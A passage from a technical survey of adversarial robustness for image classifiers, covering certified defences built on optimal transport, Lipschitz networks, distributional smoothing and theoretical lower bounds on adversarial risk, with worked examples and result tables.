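That version gave both an upper and a lower bound on the worst expected loss. A W₁ adversary can approach the upper bound if the steepest linear piece of the loss extends without limit, as in linear regression. The adversary can then move fewer and fewer inputs further and further along that piece, and the gain approaches Lε. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an adversary can't do this with images, and even the exact Lipschitz constant can overstate the damage. The current version does not list these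 certificates among its contributions. For deep networks it offers attacks, which give lower bounds on the worst error rate.

Transformers are harder still to bound, because the slope of their standard attention layer has no upper limit over all inputs. In *OTAD*, Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024) prove a bound for inputs of limited size. For a single attention layer with 12 heads and 64 image patches, each represented by 384 numbers, their formula gives a slope limit of about 380, even if every patch vector has length 1 and the squared entries of every weight matrix sum to 1.

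### Training with the transport dual

Another option is to build the slope limit into the network. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020) starts from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula. It treats the inputs labeled 1 and −1 as two distributions, P₊ and P₋. Choose the 1-Lipschitz function f with the largest gap between its average over P₊ and its average over P₋. That gap equals the W₁ distance between the classes, and f(x) can also serve as a classifier's score for the input x.

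On its own, this makes a poor classifier. Suppose all the negative examples are at 0 on a line, 80% of the positive ones are at 1 and the other 20% at 11. The function f(x) = x is optimal, and averages 3 on the positive examples and 0 on the negative ones. A threshold halfway between these averages, at 1.5, misclassifies 80% of the positive examples, even though the classes don't overlap.

Serrurier and colleagues therefore add a *hinge loss*, which penalises any example whose score is not on the correct side of zero by at least a margin m. Over 1-Lipschitz functions f, they minimise

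E_P₋[f(x)] − E_P₊[f(x)] + α · E[max(0, m − y·f(x))],

where α sets the weight of the hinge term. In the example with m = 0.5, the function f(x) = x − 0.5 keeps the largest possible gap and has no hinge loss. It classifies every example correctly.

The score also gives a certificate for each input. Since f changes by at most 1 per unit of ℓ2 distance, an attacker must move x by at least |f(x)| to change the score's sign. In the example, the score at 1 is 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. With more than two labels, the network has one 1-Lipschitz output per label, and the certified radius is half the gap between the two highest outputs, because an attacker can lower one while raising the other. Computing this radius takes one pass through the network, whereas Wasserstein smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies of the input.

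These radii also give a certificate for the distributional ball. The greedy knapsack rule requires each input's distance to misclassification, and replacing that distance with a certified lower bound can only overstate the error rate. For example, if four correctly classified inputs have true distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and certified radii half as large, the rule guarantees 43.75% accuracy at a W₁ radius of 0.05, while the true worst case is 62.5%.

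An ℓ2 certificate converts to a weaker guarantee over the pixel-mass ball. Moving a share ε of an image's brightness between pixels changes the image by at most √2 · ε‖x‖₁ in ℓ2 distance. For a digit whose pixels sum to 100, a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.41 therefore covers a pixel-mass radius of 0.01, provided the total brightness stays the same.

### How the layers keep the slope at one

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz, so Serrurier and colleagues constrain each layer. They divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They then use an iterative procedure to push all the singular values towards 1, so that the layer doesn't shrink any direction either. They also replace ReLUs, which set negative values to zero, with functions that sort the values in pairs or all together, because sorting preserves the length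 of the vector.

Convolutional layers need a further correction because the same weights act on overlapping parts of the image. Serrurier and colleagues estimate this correction from the average overlap and acknowledge that it is not a strict upper bound, so their certified radii for convolutional networks are approximate. If the true slope were 1.1 instead of 1, every radius would be 10% too large.

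The experiment tested the method on CelebA face photographs, where the network had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses. The table gives percentage accuracies under ℓ2 attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

| Attack and radius | Adversarial training | 1-Lipschitz, hinge loss only | 1-Lipschitz, transport and hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
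| FGSM, 2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| PGD, 2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 2 | 32.1 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| FGSM, 5 | 83.0 | 37.7 | 64.0 |
| PGD, 5 | 61.4 | 34.9 | 69.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 5 | 13.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 |

At a radius of 2, the transport term lowered ordinary accuracy by about one point and raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack by about 8 points. The result at a radius of 5 is less impressive than it looks, because only 38% of the people in the photographs wore glasses, so a classifier that always answered "no glasses" would score 62% under any attack. The accuracies measured under attack are upper bounds on robust accuracy, unlike *certified accuracy*, the share of images with both a correct label and a certified radius at least as large as the attacker's.

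### Does the slope limit cost accuracy?

Gai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks "lack sufficient expressive power". In their CIFAR-10 tests, a 1-Lipschitz convolutional network correctly classified 77.8% of unaltered images, while an ordinary Transformer reached 90.3%.

In principle, however, the limit excludes no decision boundary. For any two-label classifier, the distance to the boundary, taken as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz function that makes the same decisions. Serrurier and colleagues also prove that if the two classes are equally common and more than 2ε apart, a function of slope at most 1/ε that minimises their loss makes no errors. Gai and colleagues themselves cite a proof that networks with sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function.

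The accuracy gap must therefore come from the networks' size and how they learn. Gai and colleagues similarly suggest that a strict limit throughout training may stop the network from finding a better Lipschitz function. A sorting network large enough to match an ordinary one may exist, but the proof does not show how to train it.

### Adding the limit after training

Their own method, OTAD, trains an ordinary network first and limits the slope afterwards. The network consists of blocks that each add a small change to their input, and training penalises the total squared change. This encourages the network to move the training images to their features by something close to an optimal transport map. Such a map follows the slopes of a convex function, which Gai and colleagues use to classify a new image:

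1. Find the ten nearest training images and look up their features.
2. Look for a convex function whose slopes at those images equal their features, and whose slope changes at a limited rate.
3. Compute a feature for the new image that fits such a function, and pass it to the network's final layer.

If no suitable function exists, the algorithm loosens the limit or replaces some of the neighbours. For photographs, another small network determines which training images are near. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and a dash marks a combination with no result.

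| Model | Unaltered | PGD | AutoAttack | Attack on the neighbour search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 (best variant) | 89.4 | 74.1 | 71.7 | – |
| 1-Lipschitz convolutional network | 77.8 | 45.9 | 41.8 | – |
| OTAD, ResNet search | 91.2 | 86.1 | – | 9.5 |
| OTAD, ResNet search, fast solver | 91.1 | 85.8 | 76.3 | – |
| OTAD, attention search | 60.6 | 59.0 | – | 49.6 |

The 9.5% in the last column should be used instead of the 86.1%, because the Lipschitz bound holds only while the neighbours stay the same. An attacker who changes them can make the feature jump. A more robust neighbour search kept 49.6% accuracy under attack, but accuracy without an attack fell to 60.6%.

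The PGD results on MNIST also look unreliable, because an attack with access to gradients should not do much worse than a random search. At an ℓ2 radius of 3, OTAD's accuracy was 94.7% under PGD but 41.6% under Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. The 1-Lipschitz network's accuracy was 94.9% under PGD and 26.1% under Square Attack.

OTAD is also slow, taking about 2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 11 seconds per ImageNet image. Replacing the solver with a trained network cut the time per ImageNet image to 0.014 seconds, but the network only approximates the solution that the slope limit depends on.

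### Smoothing the accuracy of any network

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses added noise to certify accuracy over the distributional ball without needing to know anything about the network's slope. The model adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each image and classifies the result once, without taking a vote over many noisy copies.

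Let h(x, y) be the probability that the noisy copy of x gets the correct label. If two images are an ℓ2 distance d apart, the probability of any outcome differs between their noisy copies by at most

ψ(d) = erf(d / (2√2 σ)),

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. The difference in h is therefore at most ψ(d), whatever the network.

Now take a transport plan that turns P into Q with an average movement of at most ε. The change in accuracy is at most the average of ψ(d) over the plan. Because ψ is concave, this is at most ψ of the average distance, so

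accuracy on Q ≥ accuracy on P − ψ(ε).

The slope of ψ is at most about 0.4/σ, so smoothing in effect makes accuracy a Lipschitz function. The table gives the largest possible loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| σ | W₁ radius 0.1 | W₁ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15.9 | 68.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 38.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 19.7 |

More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers the starting accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a certificate from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds and held with 99.9% confidence. The certificate covers the model's overall accuracy and gives no guarantee for any single image.

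Kumar and colleagues compared their certified accuracy with the accuracy of an undefended network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Their attacker skipped any image that needed a change above a chosen threshold, which is close to the greedy rule. The certified accuracy was far higher, though an adversarially trained network would have been a harder comparison.

The method also works with other distances between images. For colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues multiply the red, green and blue channels by powers of two, rescale the image so that its brightest value is 1, and measure the distance by the size of the exponents. The distance is infinite for any other change. One version of the model keeps only one colour channel, chosen at random. Rescaling then cancels any multiplication of that channel, so the certified accuracy stayed at 87.1% at every radius. This guarantee covers only colour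 shifts of this kind.

The bound works in both directions, so it also limits attempts to make data "unlearnable" by slightly altering published images so that a model trained on them performs well on similarly altered images but badly on clean ones. If the average ℓ2 change is at most ε, a smoothed model's accuracy on clean images can be at most ψ(ε) lower than on altered ones. Kumar and colleagues confirmed that the two accuracies stayed close, but smoothing substantially reduced both. They assumed that whoever alters the images uses a fixed model and treats each image independently.

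### From the test set to the population

A Lipschitz certificate extends easily to a ball around the population if the network was fixed without using the test images. The only unknown is then the population's mean loss. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, this mean exceeds the mean over 10,000 independent examples by more than 0.02 with probability at most exp(−8), or 0.03%. Allowing for this error raises the worst expected loss in the first example from 0.4 to 0.42.

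Training is harder to analyse because the network depends on the same data. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, compare the lowest worst-case loss that any network in a given family can achieve around the population, V, with the same quantity around n training examples, Vₙ. If the losses lie between 0 and β and have a common slope limit, then for any η > 0

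probability that V − Vₙ ≥ 2Dₙ + η is at most exp(−2nη²/β²),

and the same holds for Vₙ − V. With 50,000 examples, β = 1 and η = 0.01, the probability is at most 0.005%. The term Dₙ measures the complexity of the family of losses. It shrinks to zero as n grows under suitable assumptions, but it may be large for a deep network at realistic sample sizes. Birrell and Shen also prove that a network with the lowest worst-case loss on the sample is nearly optimal for the population, although ordinary training may not find that network.

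Birrell and Shen's results cover adversaries that earlier theory did not. One is penalised only for moving an input further than δ. The slope limit L bounds the extra loss it can cause by doing so. If the penalty is λ times the square of the distance beyond δ, the extra loss is at most L²/(4λ), or 0.1 for L = 2 and λ = 10. Another adversary can also give more weight to the examples with the highest loss, though they analyse this case only for classification.

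| Method | What it promises | For which ball | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope limit on the loss | Expected loss rises by at most Lε | Distributional, W₁ | L is usually far too large for deep networks |
| Activation patterns | The same, with a smaller L | Distributional, W₁ | The number of patterns doubles with each ReLU |
| Serrurier and colleagues | One prediction stays the same | ℓ2 ball around one image; the greedy rule extends it to distributional balls | Special layers; approximate for convolutions |
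| OTAD | Limited slope while the neighbours stay the same | ℓ2 ball around one image | Fails when an attacker changes the neighbours; slow without the fast solver |
| Kumar and colleagues | Accuracy falls by at most ψ(ε) | Distributional, W₁ | Noise lowers ordinary accuracy |
| Birrell and Shen | The best worst-case loss on the sample is close to the population's | Distributional, for many transport costs | Bounded loss with a slope limit; Dₙ may be large |

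## How robust can any classifier be?

Some errors under attack are unavoidable. If an attacker can turn a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog into the same image, a classifier has to give that image a single label, which will be wrong for one of the two originals. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) and *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) use optimal transport to count these conflicts and so find the lowest adversarial risk that any two-class classifier can achieve, whatever its size or training method.

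Their attacker may change each input by up to ε, which is equivalent to a W∞ distributional ball. But they solve a transport problem between the two classes, not between clean and altered data.

### Counting the conflicts

Let the two classes be equally common, with input distributions P₊ and P₋. Two inputs conflict if they are at most 2ε apart, because their midpoint is then within ε of both. Now let moves of up to 2ε be free and longer moves cost 1 per unit of mass. The cheapest plan from P₊ to P₋ has a cost D, which is the share of the mass that cannot avoid a long move. Then

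lowest adversarial risk = ½(1 − D).

No classifier can do better. The optimal transport plan pairs the mass of the two classes, and conflicting pairs make up 1 − D of the total. The attacker can cause at least one error in each conflicting pair, so the error rates on the two classes add up to at least 1 − D, and their average is at least (1 − D)/2.

A classifier that does this well comes from *Strassen's theorem*, a form of Kantorovich duality for costs of 0 and 1. It states that D is the largest possible value of

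P₊(A) − P₋(points within 2ε of A)

over closed sets A. Take a set A that reaches this value, or comes as close as desired, and give the positive label to every point within ε of A. A positive input in A is safe, because the attacker cannot move it further than ε from A. A negative input more than 2ε from A is also safe, because it stays more than ε away. The average error rate is then at most ½(1 − D).

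Pydi and Jog's short proof covers classifiers whose positive region is a closed set. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the formula for all measurable classifiers and showed that at least one of them reaches the minimum. With ε = 0, the formula gives the lowest ordinary error rate. D is zero exactly when the W∞ distance between the two classes is at most 2ε, and no classifier can then do better than random guessing.

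The formula also gives a lower bound for W₁ and W₂ distributional balls of radius ε, because an adversary that can share its budget across inputs is at least as strong, but this bound can be too low. Suppose two classes are equally likely, one always has the input 0, and the other is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.25, half of the second class is within 2ε of 0, so the formula gives a minimum risk of 25%. The W₁ distance between the classes is 0.5, so an adversary with a W₁ budget of 0.25 can move both classes to a common distribution and force an error rate of 50%.

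### Examples with normal distributions

Suppose each input is a number drawn from one of two normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and unit variance. Without an attacker, the best classifier puts its threshold at 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of inputs.

With ε = 0.5, moves of up to 1 carry no penalty. Shifting the whole negative class to the right by 1 centres its curve at 0, where it overlaps the positive curve by 61.7%. At most 38.3% of the mass needs a longer move, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least ½(1 − 0.383), or 30.9%. The threshold at 0 achieves this bound. An attacker can push a positive input across it only if the input is below 0.5, and a negative input only if it is above −0.5. Each of these happens for 30.9% of the inputs in its class. Since the lower bound from the transport plan equals the classifier's risk, both the plan and the classifier are optimal.

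With ε = 1, a free shift of 2 puts one curve on top of the other, so D is zero and the lowest risk is 50%. For larger ε, the threshold errs more often than a classifier that always answers "positive". At ε = 1.5, their error rates are 69.1% and 50%.

The best classifier was the same at ε = 0 and ε = 1 because the classes had equal variances. Suppose instead that both classes have mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best classifier assigns inputs near zero to the narrow class and the rest to the wide one. Pydi and Jog's formula for this case shows that the boundary moves outwards as ε grows.

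| Boundary | Error without an attack | Error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ±1.36, best without an attack | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| ±2.35, best at ε = 0.5 | 38.9% | 45.5% |

The most robust classifier is 5 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed inputs than the most accurate classifier. Better training could not avoid this trade-off, because each classifier's decision boundary is already the best possible for its purpose.

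Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar trade-off for inputs with many features and an ℓ∞ attacker. In an example with 101 independent features of unit variance, the class means are ±1 on the first feature and ±0.2 on each of the others. The hundred weak features are very informative together, and the lowest possible error without an attack is 1.3%. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 can cancel all the weak features and reduce the means on the first to ±0.8, so the best classifier uses only the first feature and has an error of 21.2%.

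### Finite datasets and matchings

For two classes with the same number of examples, finding D is a matching problem. The goal is to form as many pairs of conflicting examples as possible without using any example twice, where each pair forces one error.

Suppose each class has five examples. Example a₁ of the first class conflicts with b₁, b₂ and b₃ of the second, and b₃ also conflicts with a₂ and a₃. Although there are five conflicts, a matching can include at most two of them, such as a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₃. That leaves three of the five examples in each class unmatched, so D = 0.6 and the lowest risk is 20%, or two errors in ten examples.

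A classifier can reach this limit by leaving a₁ and b₃ unprotected. Every conflict involves one of them, so the classifier can protect the other eight examples. By the Kőnig–Egerváry theorem, the smallest set of examples to leave unprotected is always the same size as the largest matching.

### Bounds for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. The error rates of adversarially trained networks under a PGD attack in the ℓ2 norm were above the bounds, and the gap grew with the radius. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

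CIFAR-10 was the hardest of the three datasets to train on but had the best-separated classes. Reducing the best possible classifier to guessing took a much larger ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 than on the other two. Pydi and Jog likewise found that the bound for CIFAR-10 cats and dogs remained at zero up to an ℓ∞ radius of 40/255. At the usual test radius, which is a fifth of that, the strongest networks described earlier still misclassify nearly 30% of images.

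Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the comparison to more classes. They trained a network with TRADES to distinguish CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships. Its error rate stayed close to 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at an ℓ2 radius where the lowest possible error on the same images was almost zero.

With all ten classes, they compared the bounds with the best certified networks on a leaderboard at the time.

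| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified network's error | Lower bound for any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | about 0 |
| MNIST | 2 | 44% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 60% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 80% | about 0 |

Conflicts between images therefore do not explain these networks' errors. On the three-class CIFAR-10 problem, Dai and colleagues tried larger networks, which helped only at the smallest radius. They also tried removing the images that even an optimal classifier would sometimes get wrong, but this raised the training error from 57% to 64%. The cause could be the kind of function a network can represent or the way training searches for it.

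### Why a sample can understate the limit

A bound of zero on a dataset does not show that robust classification of new images is possible. In the first normal example, two random samples almost never share an exact value, so the sample bound at ε = 0 is zero even though the true lowest error is 15.9%. A classifier can fit the sample perfectly by memorising it, but this doesn't help it classify new inputs.

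The sample bound is also too low on average at every other radius. The best classifier for the population has an expected adversarial risk on a random sample equal to the population's minimum, but the best classifier for that sample does at least as well on it, and usually better. The bound tends to rise with more examples because there are more chances to find close pairs.

Dai and colleagues measured this effect on MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7. The table gives the lowest possible error as a percentage. The full training set has about 6,000 digits per class, and the other two sets have about 1,000.

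| ℓ2 radius | Full training set | Part of the training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 2.60 | 1.93 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 10.98 | 8.77 | 7.73 |
| 3.5 | 25.87 | 22.83 | 21.81 |
| 4 | not computed | 40.83 | 39.87 |

Pydi and Jog tried to correct for the gaps between images by replacing each image with a cloud of normally distributed noise. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, this raised the bound from zero to 25%. But the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. For two images that average distance apart, their formula gives an error of about 16% from the noise alone. The 25% bound therefore applies to extremely noisy images and gives little information about ordinary photographs.

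### More than two classes

With three or more classes, it matters whether the conflicts between pairs share a common point. For example, three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, might lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1.8. At ε = 1, every pair conflicts, but no point is within reach of all three inputs. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input can protect only one of them, so its error is at least 67%.

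A randomised classifier can reduce the error to 50%. At any point within reach of two of the inputs, it picks one of their two labels with equal probability, so each input gets the right label half the time. This works only if the attacker cannot predict the random choice. At ε = 1.04, the centre of the triangle comes within reach of all three inputs, and even a randomised classifier has an error of 67%.

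Dai and colleagues turn this reasoning into a linear program. Let p_v be the weight of example v and q_v the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst allowed change. The highest possible robust accuracy is the solution to

maximise Σ_v p_v q_v
subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_{v in e} q_v ≤ 1 for every group e.

A group contains examples from different classes that the attacker can move to a single point. The label probabilities at that point add up to 1, which gives the constraint. With two classes, some optimal solution has every q_v equal to 0 or 1, so randomness gives no advantage. With more than two classes, randomness can help, and finding the best deterministic classifier is NP-hard.

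García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, reached the same problem from transport theory, with results that also cover continuous data. Their adversary moves the distribution μᵢ of each class i to a new distribution νᵢ, at a transport cost C(μᵢ, νᵢ). The lowest risk, minus the adversary's cost, is

1 − min { total mass of λ + Σᵢ C(μᵢ, νᵢ) }, where λ ≥ νᵢ everywhere for each class.

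The best classifier against the moved data picks the most common class at each point. Its accuracy is the total mass of the smallest λ that satisfies λ ≥ νᵢ for every i, so the adversary tries to make the classes overlap as much as possible. If two conflicting inputs each have mass 0.5, λ has mass 1 when they stay apart and 0.5 when the adversary moves both to their midpoint. No classifier can then be more than 50% accurate. For an ordinary per-input attack, C is zero if no mass moves further than ε and infinite otherwise.

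This is a variant of the *Wasserstein barycentre* problem, which is to find a distribution close to several others in Wasserstein distance. It is also a *multimarginal* transport problem, in which a single plan matches several distributions instead of two. García Trillos and colleagues use this form to show that an optimal attack needs to merge only groups of at most K examples, where K is the number of classes.

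### Computing the multiclass bound

The number of possible groups grows extremely quickly, and ten classes with 100 examples each already have more than 10²⁰. One remedy is to ignore groups above a certain size. This removes some of the attacker's options, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. Dai and colleagues show that keeping only groups of up to m examples is equivalent to giving the classifier m labels, one of which is correct.

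García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, derive a limit on how much this simplification can lower the bound. Suppose the optimal attack merges at most three examples at a time, and the points where it merges three have a total λ-mass of 0.04. Keeping only pairs then lowers the bound by at most 0.04 × (3/2 − 1), or 2 percentage points. They solve the reduced problem with a linear program or, approximately, with a multimarginal form of the Sinkhorn iteration.

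In practice, including the larger groups has had little effect on the bound. On the CIFAR-10 training set at an ℓ2 radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the bound. At a radius of 4, the calculation took about 3 minutes with pairs alone and nearly 3 hours with groups of three. With groups of four, it had not finished after a day. In their three-class tests, groups of three raised the bound only once the bound had passed 40%.

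Small groups may not be enough when many classes overlap. Penka (2024), in *Genetic Column Generation for Computing Lower Bounds for Adversarial Classification*, allows groups of every size but examines only a few of them. A few can be enough because some optimal attack on N examples uses at most N groups, however many classes there are.

1. Start with every example in a group of its own, which corresponds to no attack.
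2. Solve the linear program using only the current groups.
3. Take a group that the solution uses, and either add an example from another class or exchange one of its members.
4. Keep the new group if a ball of radius ε can contain all its members, and repeat from the second step.

Stopping early is safe, since every intermediate solution is an attack the adversary could carry out. On 1,000 artificial points in ten overlapping classes, an exhaustive search at the largest radius found 9.7 million groups. Penka's method came within 1% of the exact bound at every radius tested. It was equally close on 3,000 images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, for ℓ2 radii up to 5.4. At that radius, the exhaustive search took 45 minutes and found groups spanning up to 11 classes. At larger radii, Penka's search did not converge, so those bounds may be too low.

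Penka also replaced the fixed radius with a penalty on the squared W₂ distance. The dual solution assigns each example a value, and a new group is worth adding only if its members' values add up to more than the group's cost. This test speeds up the search, but on the CIFAR-100 images the search still converged only for weaker adversaries.

### The best classifier and the best attack

In an ordinary attack, the classifier is chosen first and the attacker responds to it. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim prove that going second gives the attacker no advantage when the classifier can be any measurable function and can use randomness. An adversary who has to choose the altered distribution first can force the same error rate. An equilibrium therefore exists, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

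The first normal example has a simple equilibrium at ε = 0.5. The adversary moves every input in the negative class right by 0.5 and every input in the positive class left by 0.5, so the means become −0.5 and 0.5. The best threshold for this altered data is 0, and the adversary cannot do better against that threshold than to move every input 0.5 towards it. The error rate at this equilibrium is 30.9%.

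In the triangle with ε = 1, the adversary moves each input to one of its two overlaps at random, and the classifier guesses between the two possible labels. There is no equilibrium without randomness, because an adversary who knows the classifier's fixed answers can raise the error from 50% to 67%.

In practice, adversarial training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, because a network can represent only some functions, its loss is not convex in its weights, and PGD may miss the best attack. The network and the attacks can instead keep changing in response to each other.

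### How far can a sample bound stray?

A *central limit theorem* describes how an estimate from n random examples varies from one sample to another. For many quantities, the variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and follows a normal distribution. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proved the first such theorems for the lowest adversarial risk.

They had to exclude the usual attacker with a fixed radius, because the lowest risk can then jump when the data change slightly. In their example, three equally likely inputs from different classes lie at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the attacker has an ℓ1 radius of 1. All three can reach (0, 0), so the lowest risk is 2/3. If the third input moves even slightly to the left, it can no longer reach any point that the others can, and the lowest risk falls to 1/3. The lowest risk on a sample can therefore be very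 different from that on the population, even when the two are almost identical.

Kim and Kwon instead charge the adversary a smoothly rising price, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ with p greater than 1. Let Rₙ be the lowest risk on n examples after subtracting the adversary's cost. Their first theorem shows that, as n grows,

√n × (Rₙ − average value of Rₙ) approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var g(X, Y).

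The function g gives each example its dual value. For an optimal classifier, this is the lowest sum of the correct label's probability and the transport cost that the adversary can reach. If g has a standard deviation of 0.3 and n is 10,000, the typical error of Rₙ is 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

This measures variation around the average sample bound, which may be below the population's value. The second theorem removes this bias, but only after adding noise to both the sample and the population, so it gives the uncertainty in the lowest risk for noisy data.

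Both theorems require g to be unique, since two optimal versions of g could have different variances. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes if each has a probability density on a connected region and the optimal attack leaves some data unmerged. For more than two classes, uniqueness remains an assumption.

They also show that, with the same kind of transport cost, a subsequence of the best classifier-attack pairs converges to an optimal pair for the population as the sample grows. But learning a classifier this way may take an enormous amount of data. For inputs with d ≥ 3 dimensions, the bound on its excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size. This is the same impractical rate as in Bai and colleagues' guarantees for unseen images. If the images effectively vary along only about 20 dimensions, halving the main term of a refined bound takes about a million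 times as much data. None of these results covers the error from using a neural network instead of the best possible classifier.

### Radii that no certificate can reach

No method can certify a higher robust accuracy than the most robust classifier achieves. In the normal example with means of −1 and 1, this limits certified accuracy to 69.1% at ε = 0.5 and to 50% when ε is 1 or more. For the MNIST training digits 1, 4 and 7, the limit is 89.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 3 and 74.1% at 3.5. On the smaller training sample, it is 59.2% at a radius of 4.

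The distance between images also limits their certified radii. If two correctly classified images from different classes are a distance d apart, their radii cannot add up to more than d, because otherwise the certified balls would overlap. For each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues measured the average ℓ2 distance from a training image to the nearest one in another class. These averages ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 on MNIST and from 8.2 to 10.9 on CIFAR-10. Two images separated by the smallest average cannot both have a certified radius above about 2.2 on MNIST or 4.1 on CIFAR-10. The usual CIFAR-10 test radius of 0.5 is far below that, so better certificates are still possible in principle, at least for the images in the dataset.

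At the largest radii, the bound may mean that the threat model is too generous, because an altered image keeps its original label even if it now looks like a different digit. Pydi and Jog discuss another definition of adversarial risk, which instead uses the correct label of the altered image. Under that definition, a classifier that is always right has no adversarial risk at any radius, and the transport bound does not apply.

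The same reasoning works for the pixel-mass ball, though nobody appears to have computed the bound. Under the original definition, which normalises brightness, a half-and-half blend of two greyscale images is half their W₁ distance from each. Two images therefore conflict when the W₁ distance between them is at most 2ε. At ε = 0.1, digits from different classes would have to be within 0.2 of each other to conflict, which is a fifth of the distance produced by a one-pixel shift. Clearly written digits are unlikely to be that close, so the tiny radii of current pixel-mass certificates probably result from the certification methods, not unavoidable conflicts. The corrected ball of Hu and colleagues also requires equal total brightness, which two different images rarely have, so a bound computed from a finite dataset would be close to zero at every radius.
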